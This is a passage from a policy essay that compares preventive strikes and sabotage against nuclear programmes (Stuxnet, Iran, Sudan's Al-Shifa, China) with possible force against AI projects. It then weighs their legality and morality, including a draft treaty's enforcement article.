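Broken machines alone cannot account for the officials' figure. If all 9,000 centrifuges had been running, losing 1,000 for a year would have reduced output by about six weeks' worth. For the delay to reach two years, engineers would have to have lost confidence in the plant, slowed it down and searched for faults that did not exist. That is possible, but hard for outsiders to measure. Barzashka's evidence is also incomplete, because rising output does not show how fast output would have risen without the attack.

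Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone. It spread to roughly 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, where it did little harm. Iran invested in its own hackers afterwards. American officials blamed Iran for attacks in 2012 on American banks and on the oil company Saudi Aramco, where the attackers wiped about 30,000 computers.

Secret sabotage also becomes less effective with use, because the target learns to suspect it. Engineers who blame their machines for a failure may give up on a sound design, but if they suspect sabotage, they will improve the plant's security. After 2010, Iranian engineers had good reason to suspect sabotage whenever something broke.

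### Iran since June 2025

By mid-2025 Iran had far exceeded the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement. Israel's government said Iran was getting close to a bomb. American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, but President Trump said this assessment was wrong. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning.

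The campaign lasted 12 days, and on 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear sites. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the plants they hit, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, but the Pentagon said a week later that it was closer to two years.

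The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based monitoring group, counted 1,190 dead in Iran and identified at least 436 of them as civilians. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. These figures cover the whole war, which also included attacks on military bases, commanders and scientists. The war killed about a hundred times as many people as a 1981 attack on a nuclear programme, which killed 11. The toll was higher because this time the attack on the nuclear programme was part of a much larger campaign and Iran could hit back.

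The bombing disrupted inspections as well as enrichment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and that Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July 2025. It also records that the two sides agreed in Cairo in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, when the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding a full account of Iran's uranium. PBS reported that Iran let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged sites at least once between June 2025 and February 2026, but never into the bombed ones.

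Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran on 26 February 2026. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. The attacks damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, a working nuclear power station.

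The danger spread beyond Iran. Grossi told the board in June that on 17 May a drone had damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant had to use its emergency diesel generators (IAEA (2026)).

The table shows what inspectors can and cannot check.

| What inspectors need to check | Last firm knowledge | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
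| Uranium enriched up to 60% | An estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which they had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unknown |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Inspections until the first attacks | No access; satellite images only |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran's declaration of 12 June 2025 | Exact location unknown; never inspected |
| Centrifuge workshops | Inspections until February 2021 | No access |
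| Bushehr power station | Inspection of 12–15 September 2026 | Inspections continue |
| Other undamaged sites | Visits between June 2025 and February 2026 | No known visits since the second war began |

In February the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA saw regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images that month and asked to go in, but Iran refused.

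The bombing therefore destroyed most of the machines but probably left most of the material. Before the attacks, inspectors knew almost exactly how much material Iran had. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the country no longer enriches uranium. This may well be true, but the IAEA cannot confirm it. The Institute for Science and International Security has named a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a place where Iran might rebuild.

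In its November report, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also objects to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and wants guarantees that what it tells inspectors will stay confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The argument suits a government with something to hide, but it is hard to dismiss, because the United States and Israel could use an honest account of where the uranium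 is to choose targets.

The conflict was still unresolved in early December. The two governments had signed a memorandum in June that aimed to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, continuing strikes and an American naval blockade. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the Americans had "bombed the negotiating table". RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the head of Iran's security council insists the enriched uranium will stay in the country.

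Supporters of the strikes can say that Iran has produced no known bomb and has lost its main enrichment plants. Critics can say that Iran now has a stronger motive to build a bomb, and that outsiders would be less likely to notice if it did. It is too early to tell who is right, and early verdicts can mislead. The raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor looked like a clean success in 1982, a year and a half afterwards.

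### Bombing Sudan on contested evidence

In the Iranian and Syrian cases, the attackers at least hit the kind of target they intended. On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, and there is still no public proof that it had anything to do with weapons.

Two weeks earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. President Clinton's officials said that Al-Shifa was connected to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and to chemical weapons production. Their main physical evidence was soil that an agent had secretly collected near the factory. A laboratory found that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

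The case for the strike weakened within weeks. Al-Shifa made medicines, which some senior officials had not known. Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman, had bought it a few months before the strike. The United States froze his assets, then released them in 1999 when he sued. Chemists working for Idris found no trace of EMPTA at the site. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, which the United States opposed. The dispute has never been settled, and several of Clinton's advisers still defended the strike years later.

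The missiles killed one person, but the factory had supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines, perhaps half. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador at the time, later guessed that several tens of thousands of people died for lack of them. No survey supports that number, and Sudan could import some replacements. Still, the strike probably caused more than one death, because some people would have depended on the medicines.

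The mistake, if it was one, also made later action harder. The 9/11 Commission thought that doubts about Al-Shifa had probably made officials more reluctant to use force against bin Laden again. After a government attacks on poor evidence, people may not believe it even when it later has good evidence.

### China's bomb and the strike that never came

In the early 1960s, American officials feared a Chinese nuclear bomb much as some people now fear Chinese AI. China was poor, hostile and radical, and its leader, Mao Zedong, had spoken lightly of nuclear war. President Kennedy seriously considered using force. According to Fuhrmann, the options included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs.

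In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would join, or at least tolerate, action against China. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. He expected China to be cautious because any nuclear attack would invite a devastating reply. He also doubted that the United States knew where all the important facilities were, and thought China could rebuild what it lost.

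On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear programme. They preferred to let China test a bomb, though they left open the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

Debris from the test showed that the Chinese had used enriched uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected. Planners who relied on those analysts might have targeted the wrong part of the programme.

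The planner's forecast has been largely right so far. China has never used a nuclear weapon, and it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. But restraint had a downside, because Chinese help later sped up Pakistan's bomb programme. Nor can anyone tell how large the risk was, since one good outcome is consistent with either a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

The case shows that a government can be deeply alarmed by a rival's project, decide to live with it, and turn out not to need the attack it planned. It is less informative about a technology that might escape its owner's control. The planner relied on Mao's fear of retaliation, but a developer who was just as afraid could still have an accident with a very capable AI system.

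### When states attack, and whether it works

Individual cases can be chosen to support almost any conclusion, so it helps to look at the whole record. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They compared pairs of states year by year to see what made states more likely to attack or seriously consider it.

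Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states attack another state's weapons programme when they feel gravely threatened. One sign of such a threat is a history of violent conflict between the two states. In the version they published in 2010, the estimated effect of past violence was nearly three times its margin of statistical error, which would rarely happen by chance. Another research team reran their data and code in 2020 and got the same number. That rules out a calculation error but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly, which matters when there are so few.

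The target's form of government also affects whether it is attacked. Fuhrmann writes that all the non-nuclear states attacked were non-democratic, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India all built or considered building the bomb. Israel left Algeria's programme alone, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation generally deters attackers. Some governments did hold back for those reasons. India dropped its plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because officials feared condemnation, and the United States decided against attacking North Korea in 1994 partly because of the likely military consequences. But the pattern suggests that a government that is frightened enough will attack despite these risks.

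In later work, the same two researchers examined 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 to find out whether attacks delay nuclear weapons programmes. The peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. The wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the crucial sites were.

Allied attacks on a plant in occupied Norway illustrate the second group. The plant made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research and was the Germans' only source. British commandos failed to reach it in 1942, and the Germans lost only a few months of production to a bombing raid in November 1943. In 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water. In 1991 American bombers missed many of their targets in Iraq and left some nuclear sites untouched because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

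The two researchers also found that strikes worked best when launched long before the threat was imminent, which is when they were hardest to justify under international law.

### Why the record may mislead

Governments choose which programmes to attack, so the programmes they hit are not a random sample. This selection effect can make attacks look either more or less effective than they are.

Attackers prefer targets they can destroy. The programmes bombed in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one plant. Suppose ten programmes rely on a single site and ten are spread over many, and a strike would delay a single-site programme by three years and a dispersed one by six months. If states attack eight single-site programmes and two dispersed ones, the average delay is two and a half years. A government that expected that delay from striking a dispersed programme would be overestimating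 it by a factor of five.

Attackers also choose the rivals they fear most, and those may be the most determined to get a bomb. Such a government would probably have continued its programme anyway, so continuing after an attack does not prove that the attack provoked it. Choosing targets this way makes strikes look less useful than they are. Braut-Hegghammer's argument about Iraq is stronger than a simple comparison because it rests on evidence of what Iraqi leaders decided before and after the raid.

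The data omit projects that rulers quietly dropped for fear of an attack, as well as sabotage that nobody detected. The best covert operations may therefore be missing from the record. Attacks that governments considered but rejected come to light mainly where archives have opened or officials have talked, so democracies are probably over-represented among these cases.

There are so few peacetime cases that reclassifying one can change the result. People who count Osirak as a success will think that preventive strikes usually work, but if it was a failure, there is little evidence for that view besides Syria.

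### Which lessons apply to AI

The loss of inspection in Iran is the warning that applies most directly to AI. If a state bombed a rival's data centre, the rival would have strong reasons to expel any inspectors, stop publishing information and move its remaining chips to undisclosed sites. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can push a programme underground and create "a false sense of security".

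The soil sample from Al-Shifa was at least a physical trace that a second laboratory could in principle have tested. An attacker would have no comparable evidence that a training run was about to produce a dangerous model. Governments would have to rely on informants, intercepted messages and forecasts, and with present methods the forecasts are the weakest of the three.

The timing paradox would probably be worse for AI. A strike could still work during training, but nobody could test the finished model by then, so the attacker would be acting when it knew least about what it was preventing.

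Other lessons don't carry over to AI, mainly because the leading projects are in the United States and China, which both have large nuclear arsenals. None of the peacetime raids described here hit a state with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese facilities in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but held back. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear centre in 1991, but this was during a war and the missiles missed. Ukraine has hit data centres in nuclear-armed Russia, also during a war. The muted response to the raid on Syria therefore doesn't help predict how Beijing or Washington would respond to an attack.

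Civilian and military uses were already mixed before AI. Osirak was formally a civilian reactor under inspection, and the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan made medicine. Osirak had not started up, so no Iraqi depended on it, but customers do depend on a working data centre. The loss of medicines in Sudan is therefore a better guide to the harm from attacking one than the 11 deaths at Osirak.

The greatest difference between AI and Iran's nuclear programme is that weights and code, unlike centrifuges, are easy to copy. A developer can keep copies in several countries, so bombs would destroy its capacity to train but leave its latest model intact. Running that model takes far fewer chips than training it did. A strike a week after training ended would do almost nothing to stop the model it targeted.

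Spreading AI development across many sites would limit even the delay an attack caused. If a developer had ten equal sites working together and lost one, a training run with 90 days left would take 100 days. If the run depended on one site, an attack could stop it, as the attack in Syria stopped the weapons programme there. American companies have many large data centres, and foreign governments would struggle to know which ones mattered on a given day.

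A large enough attack could still delay a developer. By the formula used earlier for chip shortages, a developer that lost half its computing power and could not replace it would fall about seven and a half months behind. That is a long time when the best open-weight model trails the closed ones by about three months. The case against bombing data centres therefore rests more on retaliation, harm to bystanders, and the likelihood that the rival would rebuild in secret than on any claim that bombing would never work.

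The value of any delay also depends on how governments use it. In June 2025 the United States and Israel gained some time, and in less than three months Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to bring inspectors back. That agreement lasted ten weeks, and inspectors had still not seen the uranium when the second war began.

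## Could force against an AI project be lawful or just?

On the usual reading of international law, the attack on Iran in February 2026 was illegal. The lawyer Davit Khachatryan explains why in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. The UN Security Council had not authorised the attack, and Iran was negotiating at the time rather than attacking anyone. A government that bombed a foreign AI project would face the same two objections. It would also have to explain why force is a proper response to a model that is not yet fully trained.

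### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Because the ban covers threats, a government could break it by announcing that it will bomb a rival's data centre. The ban applies to states, whereas a company that sabotages a competitor commits a crime under national law.

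There are three exceptions. The first is consent, which must come from the state where the project is located. A government that had lost control of an AI project on its own soil could ask a foreign air force to destroy it, and the strike would not breach the Charter even if the developer objected.

The second exception is authorisation by the Security Council. Under Article 39 the Council can act against any "threat to the peace", a much wider category than an attack. It can order states to cut trade and communications with a country, and it can authorise force if it thinks those measures would not be enough. Nothing in the Charter prevents it from treating a reckless AI project as such a threat. But nine of its 15 members have to vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members can veto. The United States and China, where the leading projects are based, both have a veto, so the Council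 could act against a project in a third country but not against the leading ones.

The third exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether a state has to wait until it is attacked. The traditional standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and set fire to the ship. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

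Lawyers who accept Webster's standard allow pre-emptive force, which is force against an attack that is about to happen. The philosopher Jeff McMahan points out in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that others take Article 51 literally and reject even that. He considers it uncontroversial that preventive war is illegal. The Security Council took this position in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak.

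Governments have been less clear recently. After the attack on Iran in 2026, Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported them. Khachatryan warns that if states may attack because of what another country might one day be able to do, the rule "has no limiting principle". What states tolerate can change the law over time, so these responses could affect whether force against an AI project would be lawful.

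A claim of self-defence against an AI project would usually fail because there would be no attack, so the question of imminence would not arise. The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development. They conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, which rules out force in self-defence.

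They were writing about strategic competition, not superintelligence, but an accident would fit Article 51 even less well. A company that loses control of its model has not attacked anyone, however many people die. But if a government ordered its AI agents to shut down another country's power grid, that would be an attack carried out with AI, and the victim could respond without any new theory of self-defence.

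### Interference without missiles

A state can also break international law without using force. An act breaches the principle of non-intervention if it is coercive and concerns a matter that the target state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political or economic system. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*. The International Court of Justice (the UN's main court) set out this test in 1986 in a case between Nicaragua and the United States. In the same case, the court declined to treat an American trade embargo as a breach, which helps to explain why states can usually refuse to sell chips.

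Suppose an intelligence agency secretly adds false examples to a foreign developer's training data. The model performs badly and the company abandons it, but nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. Corn and Jensen think this data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. Whether it is coercive depends on its intended outcome, such as whether the agency wants to dictate what the other government does. They want lawyers to judge each case separately because there is little record of how states apply the rule against coercion to such operations. They conclude that a carefully designed operation might not break any rule of international law.

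That conclusion is plausible but lenient toward the saboteur. An operation meant to stop a country from developing AI deprives it of a major decision about its economy. China, for example, has a published national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. The best reply is that a government can't yield to pressure it doesn't know about, so secret sabotage may not coerce it. Lawyers have not settled whether coercion requires the victim to know about it.

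Some states take the stricter view that sovereignty is itself a rule, which a cyber operation can break without coercing anyone. France said in 2019 that another state violates French sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems. The African Union went at least as far in 2024, when it declared it unlawful for a state to gain any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure on another state's territory. Britain's attorney general had denied in 2018 that any such separate rule exists. Poisoning the data could therefore be unlawful on the French view and lawful on the British one. A government that relies on the British view has to accept that foreign agencies may do the same to its own developers.

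A state that breaks one of these lesser rules can sometimes offer an excuse. It may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop breaking the law. But Corn and Jensen find that AI research seldom breaks international law, so this excuse is usually unavailable. A state may also plead necessity if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Necessity might one day excuse a covert intrusion that stopped a dangerous training run, but it can't excuse an act of aggression.

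The second case is a cyber operation that destroys equipment. Suppose malicious software disables a cooling system and burns out 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $310 million at 2025 prices. Lawyers commonly judge such an operation by asking whether a bomb that did the same damage would count as force, and here it surely would. But governments have been reluctant to call real cyber operations uses of force. Many lawyers consider the Stuxnet attack on Iran a use of force, yet Corn and Jensen note that no state has called it one.

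Even if the operation is a use of force, the victim may not be entitled to respond with force. The International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, while the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. A saboteur who expects the victim to apply the court's threshold could therefore provoke a military response if the victim applies the American one, which is a serious risk for any scheme of deterrence by sabotage, such as MAIM.

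A missile strike on a data centre is clearly a use of force, and it is illegal unless one of the three exceptions applies. The force is used against the country where the building stands, whoever owns the computers. If Iran carried out its threat against the Stargate site, it would be attacking the United Arab Emirates as well as disrupting OpenAI's work, and the Emirates could lawfully defend itself.

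### When is a data centre a lawful target?

A state with a lawful reason to fight is still limited in what it may attack. International humanitarian law governs how states fight, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. It applies as soon as one state uses armed force against another, so it would cover even a single strike on a data centre.

An attacker may aim only at a military objective. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* explains the two-part test for whether an object qualifies. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An ordinary commercial data centre fails this test, but it may pass if an army starts running its targeting software there.

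Iran said the Amazon data centres that its drones hit on 1 March 2026 were supporting its enemies' military and intelligence activities. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found no public information that could confirm or refute this. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. That is a strong verdict, since military customers rarely disclose where their data are stored, but Moffet and Travers are right that an attacker must establish that a site is a military objective before attacking it. They were more cautious about the American and Israeli bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, because they had too little information about the sites.

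Even when a site is used for military purposes, an attack on it is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. A single data centre may hold hospital records and run the software behind a city's water supply. A fire at a data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took 3.6 million web pages offline.

A missile also can't hit only one customer's servers in a shared building. Moffet and Travers therefore think that a strike on a mixed site may be indiscriminate even if an army uses some of it. They cite the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how the law applies to cyber operations, to support the need to choose a more precise method where one exists. An attacker who could use either malicious software or a bomb may have to use the software.

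UNIDIR accepts that a site serving both civilians and armed forces can become a legitimate target, and that an attacker may count the military advantage of destroying it even if the enemy has a backup elsewhere. It leaves open whether engineers who keep such a site running could lose their protection as civilians by taking a direct part in the fighting. It also warns that cloud computing lets an army rely on data centres in neutral countries, so a war over computing power could spread to them.

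Governments that host data centres must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, and Moffet and Travers argue that this requires them to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings. Separation would protect ordinary customers, but it would also show an enemy which building to hit. A government that wants foreign armies to spare its cloud industry should accept that risk.

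This body of law is poorly suited to the danger that worries supporters of a halt. A civilian laboratory that might accidentally create an uncontrollable AI makes no contribution to military action, so its data centre is not a military objective, however dangerous the project. An army's payroll system might qualify more easily. An attacker could argue that the model will have military uses and that the building is therefore a target by its purpose, but that argument would expose nearly every large cloud company to attack and is unrelated to preventing an accident.

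### Does the size of the danger change the moral rules?

The law may be out of date, because it was written with armies in mind and a training run may not give the warning that an army gives when it is about to attack. Philosophers have long argued about whether a state may strike before a threat is imminent, and most of their arguments also apply to AI.

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), rejects preventive war because it kills soldiers who have done nothing threatening. But he thinks Webster's standard is too strict. A state may strike first, he argues, when it faces a "sufficient threat", which requires:

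- a manifest intent to injure
- enough active preparation to turn that intent into a real danger
- a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk

Walzer's example is the Six-Day War of 1967. Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president said that the aim in any war would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt planned to fire first, and he insists that fear alone gives no right to attack. He still considers Israel's attack on 5 June justified, because Egypt had deliberately put Israel in danger and Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long.

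Most AI projects would fail the first condition of this test, because a developer that risks causing a catastrophe by accident does not intend to injure anyone. A government that wanted AI to dominate its rivals would come closer to meeting it. Walzer also says that the preparations typical of an arms race don't count as a threat unless they break a limit the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly. No such limit on training runs exists today. If states agreed on one, secretly breaking it would be evidence of bad intent and would strengthen the moral case for force.

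McMahan doubts that timing matters morally in itself. He points out that all self-defence is preventive, because nobody can defend themselves against harm that has already happened. An attack in progress matters because it is good evidence that more harm is coming. He imagines a man who will soon be temporarily paralysed and whose enemy plans to kill him in hospital. The police don't believe him and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks the man is morally permitted to kill his enemy now, while he still can, although no attack is imminent.

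A distant danger can also be greater than an immediate one. An attack in progress with a 90 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people would cause 900 deaths on average. A project with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people in five years' time would cause 10,000. On the usual reading, the law permits force only against the attack. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* gives more weight to how certain the wrong is than to how soon it will happen.

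But the man in the story has read his enemy's diary, and nobody has evidence that good about superintelligence. If imminence matters as evidence, dropping the requirement makes sense only when other evidence is about as good. McMahan himself concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice.

He also asks what the people under attack have done to lose their right not to be attacked. In a later chapter, McMahan observes that nobody, to his knowledge, has argued that people who become soldiers consent to being attacked before a war has begun. A data centre technician has an even stronger complaint against being attacked. An executive who knowingly breaks a safety limit and hides the breach from inspectors has a weaker one, just as the law can punish people for conspiring to commit a crime before they carry it out. Bombs would kill both of them, which is a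 reason to prefer sabotage that destroys only data or machines.

The legal philosopher David Luban (2016; first published in English in 2004) argues that if every state had a right to preventive war, wars would become too frequent and too routine. This could happen, for example, if states were allowed to attack any rival that had at least a 10 per cent chance of attacking them. Suppose two rivals each put that chance at 8 per cent. Each then realises that the other might overestimate the danger and strike first, and puts the chance of that at 5 per cent. The combined risk is now about 13 per cent, so the rule allows each to attack the other, although neither has done anything new.

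Luban would allow preventive war only against serious threats from rogue states, meaning militaristic states with a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing capacity for more. He also requires that the target's deliberate actions be what makes the threat serious, because a looser rule would justify too many wars. That seems to rule out force against a well-meaning developer that might lose control of its AI. His reason applies even when the possible harm is extinction, because almost any state with enough chips could become a target if such threats justified war.

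In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the political theorists Buchanan and Keohane argue that institutions could solve much of this problem. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to act preventively would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. An impartial body would later check whether its claims were accurate and its actions proportionate. If not, the state would face sanctions. States that had wrongly opposed action would also face sanctions. The intervening state could also put compensation money in escrow beforehand so that it could not refuse to pay.

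If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. That would make it harder for one veto to protect a dangerous project, but China would have little reason to accept the coalition's authority over its laboratories. Cécile Fabre (2024), in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, prefers to leave the final decision with the Security Council and have a separate body decide whether the facts warrant force. She writes about intervention in wars between other states, and she takes seriously the idea that staying out militarily may be the right response even to the gravest threats. One of her concerns, that a clash between great powers could lead to cataclysm, applies directly to AI projects in nuclear-armed states.

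The case for attacking an AI project would be harder to check afterwards than the case for invading Iraq was. After the 2003 invasion, investigators could look for the weapons the US had said were there. If a state destroys a data centre halfway through a training run, nobody can find out whether the finished model would have been dangerous. Reviewers could still check narrower claims, such as how many chips the site held and whether the run exceeded an agreed limit, so an attacker should have to base its case on such claims. Also, nobody would be left to impose the penalty for wrongly blocking action if the result was human extinction.

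An irreversible danger is a good reason to act sooner. Buchanan and Keohane note that Britain and France had better grounds to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that stopping it was harder by then. If states wait for equally good grounds to fear superintelligence, it might be impossible to stop by the time they have them.

Yet every fearful government could make the same argument about a rival's project, and most would believe it. If states no longer have to show that an attack is imminent, they should have to show something else that outsiders can check. The best candidate is a serious breach of a limit that the target knew about, confirmed by someone other than the attacker. No state can meet that standard today, because no such limit exists. Until one does, the danger of superintelligence is a much stronger reason for negotiation and inspection than for bombing.

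### Article XII

The idea of using force to uphold such a limit goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to enforce the moratorium even at some risk of nuclear war. He later stressed that he meant action by states under an international agreement, not violence by individuals.

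The institute's draft treaty puts this proposal into legal text. Under Article XII, a member state could take what Scher and colleagues call "Protective Actions": sabotaging an AI project through cyber operations, seizing its chips or destroying its hardware by military means. They argue that threats of force would back any such treaty anyway, and that writing them down strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to limit abuse. That is a fair argument, so the article should be judged by how well its limits would work.

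**Evidence.** A state may act on "credible evidence" that another state or group is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or imminently intends to. The draft does not define credible evidence. It also applies "imminently" to the start of the forbidden work rather than to the harm, as is traditional, so a state could attack a project that was years from success. The article describes this as pre-emptive self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, but by the usual definitions much of the force it allows would be preventive.

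A single state may also destroy a site without anyone else's permission, even though inspectors would need the executive council's unanimous consent to enter it. This makes it easier for a suspicious state to use force than to get the information that might make force unnecessary. It also revives the unilateralist's curse, because the most alarmed government capable of a strike would decide for everyone.

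Force should be a last resort, so the acting state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But the article makes an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". On the figures given earlier, 10,000 hidden chips could reach the draft's banned level in three days, far too soon for sanctions to work. Nearly every case that worried a government would be time-sensitive, so states could easily come to use the exception routinely.

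**Harm to civilians.** The draft article requires states to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". If this meant that a military plan could override the protection of civilians, it would be weaker than existing law, which forbids excessive civilian harm whatever the mission requires. The article also requires actions to be necessary and proportionate, but it would be better if it stated that humanitarian law still applies.

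**Purpose and public statement.** The article forbids states to use Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change, annexation or taking resources. When a state acts, or as soon as security permits, it must publicly explain its purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, and say when it will stop. A stated end point would make it easier to notice if a campaign against a data centre turned into a wider war. But the state does not have to publish its evidence, or even show it to the other members, so after an attack like the one on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, the public would know what the attacker had intended but not whether it had been right.

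The executive council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can demand extra monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. The version of Article XII on the website for Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds a report to a conference of all the members, which would at least make the findings harder to hide.

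If the council decided these cases by consensus, as it does inspections, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the article's requirements, but the victim would probably have to choose its response before the council had ruled. The article provides no compensation for a mistaken attack. Buchanan and Keohane's impartial reviewers and escrowed money would clearly improve on the article's handling of review and compensation.

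**States outside the treaty.** The article applies to any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party". A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and get rid of its large chip clusters, and it remains open to attack if it later pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, which followed its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That precedent shows that the Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that has left a treaty, but not that other treaty members may bomb it.

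This is the article's greatest legal weakness. Member states might be able to consent in advance to some enforcement on their own territory, though lawyers would dispute whether that covers bombing a country whose government objects at the time. They cannot consent on behalf of a country that never signed. Article 103 of the UN Charter also places a state's Charter duties above those under any other treaty, so the members could not agree among themselves to a new exception to the Charter's ban on force.

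There is also a moral objection to attacking a country for exceeding a limit it had no say in, while the United States and China sit on the council that judges the case. Supporters can reply that the country's project would endanger people who had no say in it either. That reply justifies demanding inspections and, if the country refuses them, applying economic pressure, but it gives much less support to letting a single foreign government decide when to give up on talks and use force.

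The Security Council offers a better route than a stretched claim of self-defence. The draft mentions it only as one of several things to try before using force. If the United States and China ever led such a coalition, it would already include two of the Council's five veto holders. They could ask the Council to declare large secret training runs a threat to the peace, order inspections, and authorise force only if a state refused to be inspected. Russia, Britain and France would have to refrain from vetoing the resolution, and they might demand seats on the executive council in return.

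## Would threats of sabotage prevent a dangerous race or start a war?

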